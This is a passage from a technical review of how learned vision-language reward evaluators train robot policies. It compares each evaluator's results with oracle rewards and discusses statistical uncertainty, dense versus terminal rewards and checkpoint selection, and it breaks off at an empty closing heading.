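In the top row, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is √1.5, or about 1.22. The next row shows the same group, but the evaluator has wrongly scored the second attempt as a success. Training now reinforces this false positive as much as the real success, whose advantage has fallen by about 40 per cent. The fourth attempt made some progress, but its advantage has dropped from zero to a negative value, so training discourages what it did.

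The third row shows a different weakness. Suppose all four attempts succeeded, but uncertainty led the evaluator to score three of them 2 and the other 3. ALVA often underrates successes in this way. Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the small difference, so the attempt that scored 3 gets a larger advantage than the only success in the first row. GRPO can therefore turn an evaluator's inconsistency into a strong training signal even when all the attempts succeeded.

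When all scores in a group are equal, as in the last row or with four 3s, the policy has nothing to learn from. With a binary reward, about 96 per cent of groups of four contain only failures if the policy succeeds in 1 per cent of attempts, and 41 per cent do if it succeeds in 20 per cent. According to *Prism-GRPO* (2026), the robot-training system SimpleVLA-RL discards such groups and collects new ones, which is tolerable in a simulator but takes much more time and effort on a real arm.

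*SRPO* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the failures and grades them instead. A success scores 1, and a failure scores between 0 and 1, with a higher score the more its video resembles the successes in the same batch. The comparison uses embeddings from a pretrained world model, a network that has learned to predict video. Each attempt still gets only one reward, but a group of attempts that all fail in different ways now produces a signal.

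Grading doesn't solve GRPO's other problem, which is that it penalises every action in a failed attempt equally. If a robot reaches for a cup correctly and then knocks it to the floor, the correct reach gets the same negative advantage as the knock, and so does everything the robot does afterwards. *When to Stop Penalizing Actions?* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a VLM to find the error, keeps the penalty up to that point and drops it afterwards. Once success has become impossible, later actions can't change the outcome, so penalising them adds noise without changing the average update. The method beat ordinary GRPO on several simulated manipulation tasks.

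This depends on the VLM finding the right moment. General-purpose models missed most of the failed steps in tests by Leng and colleagues, so the method may rely on quite rough estimates. If the VLM picks a moment too early, the policy isn't penalized for the real mistake.

### Why training rarely starts from nothing

All three algorithms need some attempts that score better than others. An untrained agent is unlikely to produce such attempts in Kim and colleagues' kitchens. Its actions and object types combine into 579 options at every step, before the program rules out the invalid ones, and the cup task requires five manipulations in the right order, with walking in between.

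Better credit assignment can't help a policy that never succeeds. In the clearest test, *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) trained a language model on a task it never solved at the start. Four methods failed, including two that estimate the value of intermediate steps by trying out continuations from them. No continuation succeeded, so every step got an estimated value of zero. Training with those two methods for about five times as long didn't help. All the methods worked on an easier version of the task, where the model began with a success rate of about 20 per cent.

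Robot researchers usually get the first successes from people or from an existing policy. Kim and colleagues relied on the human demonstrations in their archive, but did not pretrain the policy to imitate them. IQL's policy update is itself a weighted form of imitation, though, so the distinction is smaller than it sounds. While the Q and V estimates are still about equal, all weights are close to 1 and the policy copies what is in the archive. They used these demonstrations with every evaluator they compared, and didn't test whether ALVA's scores could train an agent without them.

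In *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL*, Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2025) rely on a pretrained robot policy instead. They let it attempt each task and store only its successes. They then freeze this policy and train a small second one that adds limited corrections to its actions, with a reward of 0 or 1 per episode. Half of each training batch comes from the stored successes, so the value network always trains on some successful examples. On eight simulated tasks, this learned much faster than a method that had the stored successes but no pretrained policy to guide its attempts.

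The starting policy can be quite weak. Fei and colleagues started with a policy trained on one demonstration per task, which succeeded in 48.9 per cent of attempts on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. After 200 training steps, it succeeded in 99.2 per cent. On the group of long tasks, its success rate rose from 17.3 to 98.6 per cent.

When a policy has too few successes to learn from, its failures can sometimes be relabeled as successes. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a robot that should put a green container in a bowl but puts a roll of tape there instead. The method changes the instruction to "put the tape in the bowl" and treats the attempt as a success. The relabeled attempt is a correct example only if the new instruction names the object the robot actually moved.

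### One reward at the end or many along the way

A dense reward makes credit assignment easier because good actions are rewarded soon after they happen. It can also guide a policy that has never finished the task. The most obvious drawback is the time scoring takes. One training run in Luo and colleagues' drawer study has 5,040 episodes. At ALVA's speed, with queries run one after another, scoring each episode once would take about 37 hours, while separately scoring each of the 75 decisions in every episode would take nearly four months. The difference is smaller for evaluators such as Robometer, which score every frame they are given.

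Dense rewards also give a policy more chances to exploit errors, because the evaluator can be wrong at any step and the policy collects the reward each time. With a terminal evaluator, the policy can exploit an error only if the score for the whole episode is wrong. Even correct scores can cause trouble when they are given at every step. If a robot's reward at each step is its current progress, it can collect 32 points by staying at 0.8 for 40 steps, and finishing the task would stop the rewards. Fei and colleagues chose one reward per attempt partly because overly detailed, hand-written dense rewards can lead a policy to settle for a poor solution.

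Rewarding changes in progress removes the incentive to hover in a high-progress situation. If Φ(s) is the progress in situation s, the reward for a step from s to s′ is Φ(s′) − Φ(s). These rewards add up to the final progress minus the initial progress, so a robot that moves forward and back again gets no net reward. If Φ is learned, the policy can still exploit an error in the final score.

Luo and colleagues' control experiments allow a fairly clean comparison of dense and terminal rewards because they used true rewards, read from the simulator. Progress was the distance the requested drawer had been opened, divided by the 54 millimetres that count as success, with a maximum of 1. The dense version rewarded each change in progress as it happened, and the terminal version gave the final value once, at the end of the episode. Both versions used the same starting policy, optimiser and number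 of episodes. Before training, the policy succeeded in 23.0 per cent of attempts.

| True reward | Training runs | Change in success, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Paid once, at the end | 1 | +19.1 |
| Paid at every decision | 3 | +13.3 (single runs: +12.3, +13.1, +14.5) |

A single reward at the end was therefore enough to teach this task, but one run can't establish that it was better than the dense reward. The terminal run's 95 per cent interval, about 4.1 points either way, accounts for chance variation in the 512 test episodes but not in training. Variation in training can be large. When Luo and colleagues trained eight policies on the terminal reward from a different starting policy, the gains ranged from 11.7 to 17.6 points. That 5.9-point spread is about as large as the 5.8-point difference between the terminal run and the dense average. If the two rewards were equally good,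 the terminal run would score highest of the four runs a quarter of the time.

The result also depends on what the final score measures. A drawer opened halfway earns 0.5 here, so the terminal reward distinguishes a near miss from an attempt that never touched the handle. A binary reward does not make this distinction, and *Where Success Breaks* (2026) found that it failed to train a pretrained robot policy reliably when objects started in random positions. A reward based on how far each attempt got worked better. ALVA's four-point scale lies between these two because it is given only once but can give partial credit to an agent that picked up the cup and never reached the sink.

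## How is the gap to an oracle reward measured?

The drawer experiments that compared dense and terminal rewards used true rewards for both. The same kind of experiment can measure how much success is lost when an evaluator's score replaces a true reward. Researchers train one policy on the oracle reward and another on the evaluator's score, then test both on the true outcome. The difference in success is the *oracle gap*.

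Wan and colleagues consider improvement in the trained policy more important than an evaluator's agreement with human labels. Few papers measure this improvement, because each measurement takes a full training run.

### Changing only the reward

The comparison is fair only if the two policies differ only in their reward. Both should start from the same parameters and demonstrations, since a better start can improve performance more than a better reward. They should train with the same algorithm and the same number of practice attempts. They should be tested on the same episodes, with the objects in the same places, so that neither gets an easier set.

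Researchers have to test both policies on the true outcome, including the policy trained without it. If they tested each policy on its own training reward, an evaluator that gave every attempt the maximum score would produce a perfect result.

On a real robot, the oracle is often a person. Lee and colleagues had a human labeller reward a robot arm's successes, and compared the resulting policy with policies trained on VLM scores. All the policies were trained with the same algorithm and received the reward at the end of the episode. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) made a similar comparison on a robot that puts a lid on a pot, with a manually defined success criterion as the oracle.

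### Points, shares and baselines

Let S(O) be the true success rate after training on the oracle reward, S(E) the rate after training on the evaluator, and S(B) the rate of some baseline, such as the policy before training. Papers can then state the result in three ways:

- oracle gap = S(O) − S(E)
- share of oracle performance = S(E) / S(O)
- share of the gap closed = (S(E) − S(B)) / (S(O) − S(B))

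Suppose a pretrained policy succeeds in 60 per cent of attempts. Training on the oracle reward raises this to 80 per cent, and training on the evaluator raises it to 70, so the gap is 10 points. The evaluator-trained policy reaches 88 per cent of oracle performance but has gained only half as much as the oracle-trained policy. A policy that gained nothing from the evaluator would still reach 75 per cent of oracle performance.

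The share of the gap closed corrects for a good starting policy, but it depends on the choice of baseline. It also becomes unstable when the oracle-trained policy barely beats the baseline, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. When the baseline scores zero, it equals the share of oracle performance.

Measuring the gap in percentage points avoids both problems, but the same 10-point gap can mean different things. A drop in success rate from 95 to 85 per cent triples the number of failures, while a drop from 20 to 10 per cent halves the number of successes.

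### ALVA in four rooms

Kim and colleagues made the comparison in a simulated kitchen, bathroom, living room and bedroom, with ten randomly chosen tasks in each. Every task has two steps, such as picking up a mug and then turning on the desk lamp, and an attempt succeeds only if the agent completes both. They trained all policies with IQL, for 800,000 training steps in the bedroom and 500,000 in the other rooms.

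Besides the oracle and ALVA, Kim and colleagues tested similarity scores from CLIP, RoboCLIP and R3M, a network pretrained on videos of people handling objects. The table gives the highest success rate each kind of policy reached during training, followed by the three measures for ALVA.

| | Kitchen | Bathroom | Living room | Bedroom | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 79% | 87% | 70% | 65% | 75.3% |
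| ALVA | 68% | 70% | 50% | 43% | 57.8% |
| RoboCLIP | 26% | 36% | 30% | 25% | 29.3% |
| R3M | 11% | 34% | 32% | 18% | 23.8% |
| CLIP | 6% | 0% | 0% | 6% | 3.0% |
| ALVA's oracle gap, in points | 11 | 17 | 20 | 22 | 17.5 |
| ALVA's share of oracle performance | 86% | 80% | 71% | 66% | 77% |
| Share of the gap closed from RoboCLIP | 79% | 67% | 50% | 45% | 62% |

On average, ALVA scores 17.5 points below the oracle, reaches 77 per cent of oracle performance, and closes 62 per cent of the gap between RoboCLIP and the oracle. The last figure rises to 66 per cent with R3M as the baseline and 76 per cent with CLIP, so a weaker baseline makes ALVA look better. In the bedroom, ALVA reaches two thirds of oracle performance but closes less than half of the gap between RoboCLIP and the oracle.

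The gap is widest in the living room and the bedroom, where 15 of the 20 tasks end with turning on a lamp. No kitchen or bathroom task involves a lamp. ALVA may be poor at detecting that a lamp has come on, but Kim and colleagues don't break the results down by task, and the rooms differ in other ways.

CLIP's policies had the same demonstrations as ALVA's and almost never succeeded, so the demonstrations alone probably don't explain ALVA's 57.8 per cent. A policy trained with the same reward for every attempt would have tested this directly, since IQL would then do little more than imitate its archive. It would also have been a more natural baseline than another evaluator.

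### How far to trust the 17.5 points

Kim and colleagues' table reports each result with a ± value, such as 79 ± 2 for the oracle in the kitchen and 50 ± 0 for ALVA in the living room. These values are presumably standard deviations, like the shaded bands in their learning curves. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that a standard deviation describes how much individual runs differ, while a confidence interval describes how well we know their mean. Calculating a confidence interval from a standard deviation requires the number of runs, which Kim and colleagues don't report.

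The ± 0 suggests that there were few runs, because many runs would hardly all peak at exactly 50 per cent. Agreement between a few runs is weak evidence of precision. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, trained each method 20 times per task to measure how quickly the uncertainty shrinks with more runs. The 95 per cent interval was about ±90 per cent of the mean with two runs, ±40 per cent with three and ±22 per cent with five. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three runs than with 20, because the first few runs happened to agree.

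Even so, chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The gap has the same sign in all four rooms, and if the ± values are standard deviations between independent runs, an average over four rooms should vary by only about 2 points. The more serious doubts are about how Kim and colleagues chose and compared the policies.

Each figure in the table is the best result from tests that Kim and colleagues ran at regular intervals during training. Suppose a policy's true success rate stays at 50 per cent and it is tested 20 times, on 20 episodes each time. The best of those tests will show a success rate of about 71 per cent on average. With 100 episodes per test, the best will still show about 59 per cent. *Let's Play Again* (2019) warned that a maximum chosen in this way is likely to be an outlier. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) had already called maximum returns inadequate for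 fair comparison because training is so unstable.

Some of this inflation cancels out in the gap, since the oracle's figures are maxima too. But the maximum also hides any later decline. If a policy reaches 58 per cent and then gets worse as it learns to exploit the evaluator's mistakes, the table still shows 58. The decline would be visible only in Kim and colleagues' learning curves, not in their summary figures.

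Picking the best checkpoint also requires the true outcomes, which a deployed system wouldn't have. Its owner would have to keep the final policy or the one with the highest evaluator score, which may well be a policy that exploits the evaluator. Choosing a checkpoint on one set of episodes and testing it on another removes the inflation due to chance, but it still uses the true outcomes, which the evaluator was supposed to replace. *WireCraft* (2026), a benchmark for robots that handle cables, chose checkpoints on its own test episodes and calls the resulting figures an "optimistic, best-observed estimate", a description that also fits Kim and colleagues' table.

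Kim and colleagues used the raw similarity scores as rewards, with the same IQL settings for every evaluator, but the evaluators score on different scales and those settings suit some scales better than others. If CLIP gives a good attempt 0.30 and a bad one 0.20, then with β at 5, IQL imitates the last action of the good attempt exp(5 × 0.1), or about 1.6, times as strongly as that of the bad one. On ALVA's scale, a one-point difference gives a ratio of about 148 before any clipping. Policies trained on CLIP's scores could therefore have done badly even if CLIP had ranked every attempt correctly.

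A constant offset matters less, because IQL compares each action with the average for its situation. But the offset doesn't cancel completely, because discounting makes a constant positive reward worth more in a shorter attempt.

Settings can decide a comparison like this. In *CRAX*, lowering PPO's clipping limit from 0.3 to 0.1 raised three methods' scores on one task from between 25 and 34 to about 81, enough to overtake a method that had outscored them. Kim and colleagues could have rescaled every evaluator's scores to the same mean and spread, or tuned β separately for each evaluator. If RoboCLIP had then reached 40 per cent, the share of the gap closed by ALVA would have fallen from 62 to 50 per cent, even though ALVA would still have been 17.5 points below the oracle. The oracle's scale could matter too, and Kim and colleagues don't state it.

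Kim and colleagues kept held objects visible in the images for every reward source, but this doesn't affect the oracle, which reads the simulator's state. With ordinary images, ALVA would probably make more mistakes, widening the gap.

They also didn't train a policy with a single-query evaluator. This doesn't affect the oracle gap, but it makes ALVA's lead over RoboCLIP hard to interpret. The lead may come partly from ALVA's two queries and list of actions, and partly from its use of a much more capable model.

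I am therefore more confident that there is a sizeable gap in these rooms than I am about its exact size, and I am least confident about the share of the gap closed relative to RoboCLIP.

### Why the oracle is not a ceiling

Kim and colleagues call their oracle an "upper-bound reference". It is a sensible reference, but a policy trained on an evaluator can beat it.

One reason is that a true reward given only for complete success can be hard to learn from. *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (2026) trained simulated robots on two manipulation tasks and found that early training on the true success signal was slow and noisy. Combining that signal with a learned reward gave the best results, beating even a dense oracle reward. Liang and colleagues tested Robometer on two simulated tasks and found that learning took between a quarter and half as much practice with its dense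 reward as with a sparse true reward.

The size of the gap, and even its sign, can therefore depend on the form of the oracle. Luo and colleagues trained drawer-opening policies with rewards from a small success classifier, which was itself trained on simulator labels. Success rose by an average of 15.8 points across six runs. The gap is 3.3 points against their single run on the terminal oracle reward, but −2.5 points against the average of their three runs on the dense oracle reward. Neither difference is large compared with the uncertainty, but a paper that reported only one of them would be misleading.

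A gap may be negative because the evaluator's scores were easier to learn from or because the oracle-trained policy had a bad run, so it doesn't show that the evaluator judges the task more accurately than the oracle. In the hardest *CRAX* tasks, the uncertainty remained large even after 20 runs because an agent occasionally failed to learn anything useful.

The oracle can also be wrong. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, audited the programs that check for success in 142 tasks from three simulated robot benchmarks. They used a language model to look for differences between each task's instruction and its code, recreated the suspicious cases in the simulator, and confirmed the errors from images. They found 61 defects in 49 tasks. Of these, 40 caused programs to accept incomplete attempts and 21 caused them to reject valid ones. One program counted an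 object as placed on a stand while the gripper still held it 21 centimetres above the stand. Another rejected a stapler on the correct mat because it was turned by 5 degrees, although the instruction didn't mention its angle.

Such a defect can distort the oracle gap when the same program supplies both the reward and the test. One of the faulty programs counts it as a success when the gripper stops above a bell without touching it, so a policy trained on this program only has to learn to hover. A policy trained with an evaluator that requires contact has to learn a harder task, but contact earns no extra credit on the test. Part of the measured gap then comes from the evaluator's correct, stricter criterion.

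Song and colleagues repaired the programs and rescored existing policies on the same attempts. Up to 9.1 per cent of a policy's verdicts changed. The policies kept their ranking on all three benchmarks, but some of the differences between their success rates changed considerably. On one benchmark, the leading policy's advantage over the runner-up shrank from 5.5 points to 0.9. Oracle gaps could be distorted in the same way, because they are also differences between two success rates and are often only a few points wide.

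Simulated physics can be wrong even when the success check is correct. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that correctly places a can in a basket. The physics engine wrongly calculates that the can overlaps the basket's thin wall, and throws it out at 22 metres per second. On five tasks with containers, 40 of one policy's 44 failures involved an error of this kind. An evaluator that watches the video would also score these attempts as failures, so some correct placements earn no reward from either the evaluator or the oracle. This may make the policies trained on the two rewards look more alike than they are.

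### Repeated runs and shared test episodes

In their drawer study, Luo and colleagues avoided most of the problems in Kim and colleagues' comparison. They trained five policies on Robometer's score and five on true task completion, all from the same initial policy and each for 40 rounds of 126 episodes. They chose round 40 as the point of comparison in advance, rather than picking a favorable round afterwards. PPO rescaled the advantages to a common spread in every round, which removes much of the effect of different reward scales.

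Each final policy then attempted the same 512 test episodes. A number called a *seed* fixes the random choices in an episode, so the policies could all start from the same situations. If some situations are unusually hard, they are hard for every policy, so much of that variation cancels out when the policies are compared.

Luo and colleagues use a *bootstrap* to account for chance variation in both the training runs and the test episodes. They draw five training runs at random for each reward, with repeats allowed, then resample the 512 test seeds in the same way, using one draw of seeds for both rewards. They recalculate the gap from this sample and repeat the procedure 20,000 times. The middle 95 per cent of the results form the interval.

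With five policies trained per reward, the oracle gap in success was 3.7 points, with an interval from about 0 to 7.6. Luo and colleagues then trained three more policies per reward on a second machine. With all eight, the gap was 4.5 points, with an interval from 1.2 to 7.8. The larger sample makes it unlikely that policies trained with Robometer succeed as often as those trained with the oracle reward, which was still just possible after five runs.

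Luo and colleagues also used a *permutation test*, which measures how often a random division of the runs into two groups would produce a difference as large as the real one. There are 252 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/252, or about 0.008. With three runs per reward there are 20 ways, so the p-value can't fall below 0.1 however different the two rewards are. Many robot studies train three or fewer policies per reward, so this test could never find a significant difference in them at the usual threshold of 0.05.

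The number of test episodes also matters, especially on real robots, where each one takes time. According to *Physical AI* (2026), researchers need about 356 independent trials per policy to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 60 and 70 per cent at the 5 per cent significance level. A similar calculation for ALVA's 57.8 per cent and the oracle's 75.3 per cent gives about 110. Lee and colleagues tested their real-robot policies in 20 trials each, which is enough to reveal a very large gap but not one of 10 points. Sequential tests can reduce the number of trials by letting researchers stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends these tests to graded outcomes, which give more information per trial than success or failure alone.

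Even with more trials, a success rate doesn't distinguish a robot that never reached the drawers from one that opened the wrong drawer. Luo and colleagues used the simulator's state to count wrong-object failures separately. In the original five runs per reward, these failures increased by 9.2 points more with Robometer than with the oracle, a difference that the 3.7-point gap in success doesn't show.

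## How close have trained policies come to the oracle?

Luo and colleagues designed their drawer study to measure the oracle gap. Most papers on learned evaluators are instead meant to show that a robot can improve without a person scoring it, which requires only success rates before and after training. A rise from 20 to 85 per cent does not show whether the true reward would have taken the same policy to 86 per cent or to 99.

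For two of the five evaluators below, RoboReward and Large Reward Models, the experiments included a comparison policy trained on human or simulator rewards. The experiments that trained real robots on rewards from Robometer, VLAC or VLMeg did not.

### RoboReward against a human scorer

Lee and colleagues ran the most direct comparison on hardware. A robot arm had to put a toy monkey on a yellow towel or pull a drawer open. The starting policy, trained on a large set of recordings made with the same type of arm, succeeded in 5 per cent of attempts with the monkey and 10 per cent with the drawer.

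This was a *diffusion policy*, which starts from random noise and removes it in several passes to produce an action. Lee and colleagues trained it with diffusion steering (DSRL), a method that leaves the policy unchanged and trains a small network to choose the starting noise. The robot can therefore learn to select the best of the movements it already knows, but it probably can't learn a wholly new one.

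Training took 6,000 steps per task, or about 86 maximum-length episodes. In one version, a person gave a reward of 1 at the end of each successful episode. In the others, the reward was a score from 1 to 5 given by either the larger RoboReward model or Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model built for reasoning about robots.

| Reward | Monkey on towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
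| Human | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

Policies trained with RoboReward fell 25 points short of the oracle, the human-trained policy, on the monkey task and 10 points short on the drawer task. Training with RoboReward closed 64 per cent of the distance between the starting policy and the oracle on the monkey task and 88 per cent on the drawer task. Training with Gemini closed 7 and 44 per cent, respectively.

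Counting only chance variation across the 20 trials per policy, the 95 per cent interval is about −4 to 54 points for the 25-point gap and about −12 to 32 for the 10-point gap. The results therefore don't rule out that RoboReward's rewards trained the robot as well as the person's did. RoboReward's lead over Gemini, 40 points on one task and 35 on the other, is too large to be explained by chance in the trials, although a second training run could have given a different result.

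The drawer task is easier to score than the towel task because an open drawer looks different from a closed one, while a monkey held just above a towel looks much like a monkey lying on it. Lee and colleagues show an episode in which the monkey was held above the towel and Gemini gave full marks. But a visible outcome helps only if the evaluator takes it into account, and Gemini also gave full marks to a robot that never opened the drawer and a 2 to one that did.

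The comparison probably favoured RoboReward in two ways. Its training data included 3,826 examples from the same type of arm, although not from these tasks or settings. It could also give partial credit, which the person did not, and this more informative scale may have made up for some of its errors.

Lee and colleagues also compared learned and true rewards on three simulated tasks, with three runs for each reward. For these tasks, they trained the evaluator on labelled episodes from the simulator, and its progress scores worked nearly as well as the true success signal. An evaluator trained on the task can apparently come very close to the oracle, but this requires true labels for that task, which a general-purpose evaluator is supposed to make unnecessary.

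### Large Reward Models against the simulator

In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) started from a much stronger policy. They fine-tuned π0.5, a general-purpose pretrained robot policy, on demonstrations and then trained it with PPO on simulated manipulation tasks that the evaluators hadn't been trained on. Each run had 30 rounds and about 768,000 steps.

Three of the evaluators are fine-tuned versions of the same open VLM. One estimates progress on a scale from 0 to 1, one classifies whether the task is complete, and one selects which of two frames is closer to the goal. The table compares them with the simulator's own reward and three evaluators from other groups.

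| Reward | Success after training | Gap to simulator reward, in points |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 55.6% | 5.1 |
| Simulator's own reward | 60.7% | – |
| LRM, progress | 58.9% | 1.8 |
| LRM, completion | 57.0% | 3.7 |
| LRM, comparison of frames | 56.6% | 4.1 |
| Robometer | 57.4% | 3.3 |
| RoboReward | 53.4% | 7.3 |
| TOPReward | 51.1% | 9.6 |

The progress evaluator, the best of those tested, came within 1.8 points of the oracle and reached 97 per cent of its performance. The oracle added only 5.1 points, so the starting policy was already at 92 per cent of oracle performance. The progress evaluator closed about 65 per cent of the gap between the starting policy and the oracle, close to RoboReward's share on the monkey task.

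Even that share is uncertain. Wu and colleagues trained one policy per reward and tested it with five seeds. Variation between the seeds alone gives the progress evaluator's 3.3-point gain a 95 per cent interval from about −1 to 7.5. That interval leaves out variation in training, which spread eight otherwise identical runs over 5.9 points in Luo and colleagues' drawer study. The 58.9 per cent also comes from the best of three settings that Wu and colleagues tried. Scoring every 5, 10 and 16 steps gave 57.8, 58.9 and 56.8 per cent respectively. The ranking in the middle of the table could easily change if the experiment were repeated.

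These rewards are also dense. The training program requests a score every ten steps and uses it as the reward at each step until the next score arrives. A policy trained on the progress reward therefore gets more reward for staying in a high-progress state, with the drawbacks described earlier. This matters most for RoboReward, which was trained to score whole episodes. The policy trained on RoboReward ended up slightly worse than it started, but that is weak evidence of how well RoboReward would work as a terminal reward.

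Wu and colleagues found no sign that training the policy had made the progress evaluator less accurate. The evaluator correctly ordered 80.1 per cent of pairs of states on the starting policy's trajectories and 93.4 per cent on a trained policy's. This is encouraging, since a policy that exploited the evaluator's errors should have lowered its accuracy. But the trained policy probably reached more finished states, which are easier to tell apart from unfinished ones, and a policy that improves by three points has not changed much.

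*Rewarding DINO* (Krack, Jülg and colleagues, 2026) also includes true rewards but doesn't measure an oracle gap. It trained policies from scratch on eight simulated tasks, using the simulator's true success signal as the main reward and a small learned evaluator only to add a bonus for each improvement. Most of the tasks needed either this bonus or the simulator's hand-written dense reward, because the success signal alone was too sparse. A learned score can therefore help a policy find the true reward, but in this study the true reward was still available to correct errors.

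### Robometer's 85 per cent

Liang and colleagues tested Robometer on a robot arm at a cluttered table. In the first task, the robot had to move a bowl from a tall dish rack to the table. In the second, it had to put corn into a pot in the rack and then put the lid on. The starting policy, π0, a predecessor of π0.5, succeeded in 20 per cent of attempts at each task. As in the RoboReward experiment, DSRL steered the frozen policy by choosing its noise.

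After 10,000 steps, which took about 40 minutes, the robot succeeded in 85 per cent of attempts with the bowl and 70 per cent with the corn and lid. With the smaller RoboReward model instead of Robometer, it succeeded in 55 and 20 per cent. Liang and colleagues attribute the difference on the bowl task to RoboReward giving top marks for handling the wrong object.

The evaluator controlled more here than in a standard terminal-reward setup. When Robometer's estimated probability of success rose above 0.6, or RoboReward gave a score of 5, the program recorded a success and either ended the episode or moved on to the lid. A false positive therefore rewarded a failure and also stopped the robot before it could finish the task. This may be why RoboReward's policy didn't improve at all on the two-stage task, where a false positive in the first stage sends the robot to look for the lid while the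 corn is still on the table.

People only had to reset the scene, but they could have scored the episodes too. Episodes on the bowl task last up to 240 steps, so 10,000 steps could be as few as 42 episodes. Without results from human-scored episodes for comparison, we can't tell from the 65-point improvement how close the policy came to the oracle.

In two other experiments, Liang and colleagues did compare Robometer with a sparse success reward, and Robometer gave better results in both. One was the simulated comparison mentioned earlier, which could only show faster learning because the researchers had chosen tasks on which the sparse reward eventually leads to nearly 100 per cent success.

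The other experiment used IQL on a fixed set of expert and clumsy demonstrations from a small robot arm. Training on Robometer's dense scores led to about 2.4 times the success rate of the best alternative, averaged over two tasks. Liang and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from three discount settings for each reward, so the exact factor is probably unreliable. Still, this is another case where training on an informative but imperfect score worked better than training on a bare success label.

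### VLAC's 200 episodes

The best-known result without an oracle control comes from *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Its evaluator, VLAC, compares two camera images and estimates how much closer the second is to the goal. The estimate is negative if the robot has undone some of its work. The robot receives this estimate as a dense reward, and VLAC also decides when the task is done.

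The policy is a smaller version of the same model. Zhai and colleagues first trained it on nearly 100 trajectories recorded while a person controlled the robot remotely, then trained it further with PPO on the real robot. The four tasks were sweeping rubbish off a table, moving a bowl to a plate, unfolding a mat and scooping rice into a cooker. Success rose from about 30 to about 90 per cent within 200 episodes. The final rates were 90, 80, 80 and 100 per cent, an average of 87.5.

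Each final rate comes from only ten trials, so nine successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 55 to nearly 100 per cent. The rise from 30 per cent is too large and too consistent to be luck, but the data can't show how far short of perfect the trained policies remain.

Zhai and colleagues also tested three kinds of human help: replaying expert demonstrations during training, restarting the robot in situations where it often failed, and demonstrating the right behaviour when it got stuck. Demonstrating when the robot got stuck gave the highest average, 97.5 per cent. Replay averaged 92.5 per cent and restarting 90 per cent (the paper's table lists 95, but its four entries average 90). These methods improve the policy's experience, so they can't replace an oracle control, which would improve the rewards for the same experience. If the version without human help falls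 short because the robot never tries the right movement, even perfect rewards may not help much.

The 200-episode figure also depends on the setup. When Zhai and colleagues trained on the bowl task with two robots at once, reaching 80 per cent took 325 episodes per robot, or 650 in total. They attribute the slower learning mainly to differences in the robots' backgrounds. With eight robots, it took 64 episodes each, or 512 in total.

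### Filtering recordings with a progress score

Wu and colleagues used an evaluator more cautiously in their real-robot experiment. They recorded 60 attempts at each of four tasks, scored them with their progress evaluator, and fine-tuned the policy to imitate the best ones. The evaluator only selected training data and the policy never practised against it, so the policy had little chance to exploit the evaluator's errors.

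| Task | Before | Filtered by LRM | Filtered by untuned Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy giraffe into bowl | 38% | 57% | 45% |
| Can onto cube | 43% | 55% | 32% |
| Open drawer | 47% | 62% | 18% |
| Tissue out of box | 8% | 88% | 95% |

The specialised evaluator improved the policy on every task. The general-purpose one improved it even more on the tissue task but cut success on the drawer task by more than half, so evaluator errors can do serious harm in curation too. A natural control would have been to train the policy to imitate the attempts that a person marked as successful. This would have required sorting only 60 recordings per task by hand, and it would have shown how much of the improvement came from the evaluator and how much from training on the robot's own successes.

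### A frozen VLM as success detector

Most evaluators in this section estimate progress. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL*, argue that a VLM should only decide whether the task is done, because VLMs are good at answering questions about images but poor at producing exact numbers. Their method, VLMeg, uses GPT-5.5 without further training.

Most of the method consists of preparing a question that GPT-5.5 can answer. At the start of each episode, a video generator fine-tuned on three to five expert recordings uses the first camera image to produce a video of the task being completed. A small network then compares the robot's camera images with the last part of this video. If none is similar enough, the episode counts as a failure and GPT-5.5 is not queried. Otherwise, GPT-5.5 receives the first image of the episode, the final image of the generated video and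 the most similar camera image, and outputs 1 or 0.

The policy also receives a dense reward for following the generated video. VLMeg multiplies the verdict by ten and adds it to the reward at every step of the episode, so it combines terminal judgment with dense reward.

Liu and colleagues trained policies from scratch on 12 simulated tasks, for 300,000 steps on all but the hardest. Their learning curves show that policies trained on VLMeg outperformed those trained on RoboReward, Robometer, VLAC and two versions of another progress evaluator on all 12. Several of the other evaluators also did fairly well on easy tasks such as closing a door. On a real arm, a policy trained on VLMeg learned to close a drawer, put an apple on a plate and stack two cubes. People stepped in to guide it less often as training went on, while a policy trained on RoboReward kept needing help.

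Liu and colleagues didn't train a policy on the true reward, although their simulator provides one. The curves therefore show that policies learned more from VLMeg than from its rivals, but not how close they came to the performance of a policy trained on the true reward.

These results also don't establish that detecting success is better than estimating progress. VLMeg had a generated video to follow, while most of its rivals had only the instruction. A fair test would give a progress evaluator the same video and the same choice of image. When Liu and colleagues removed the reward for following the video, the success verdicts alone were too sparse for efficient learning. When they removed the verdicts instead, the policy could earn high rewards by copying the expert's arm movements without moving the object. In Lee and colleagues' simulations, a learned success label did worse than learned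 progress scores, but the label had no dense reward to support it.

A small test by Liu and colleagues suggests a drawback of relying on a reference image. With the arm in roughly the same position as in the expert's final image, the VLM classified all 20 test images correctly. With the arm elsewhere, it recognised only 20 per cent of the successes. A policy that completes the task differently from the expert may therefore go unrewarded, and training would push it to imitate the expert more closely than the task requires.

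### The results side by side

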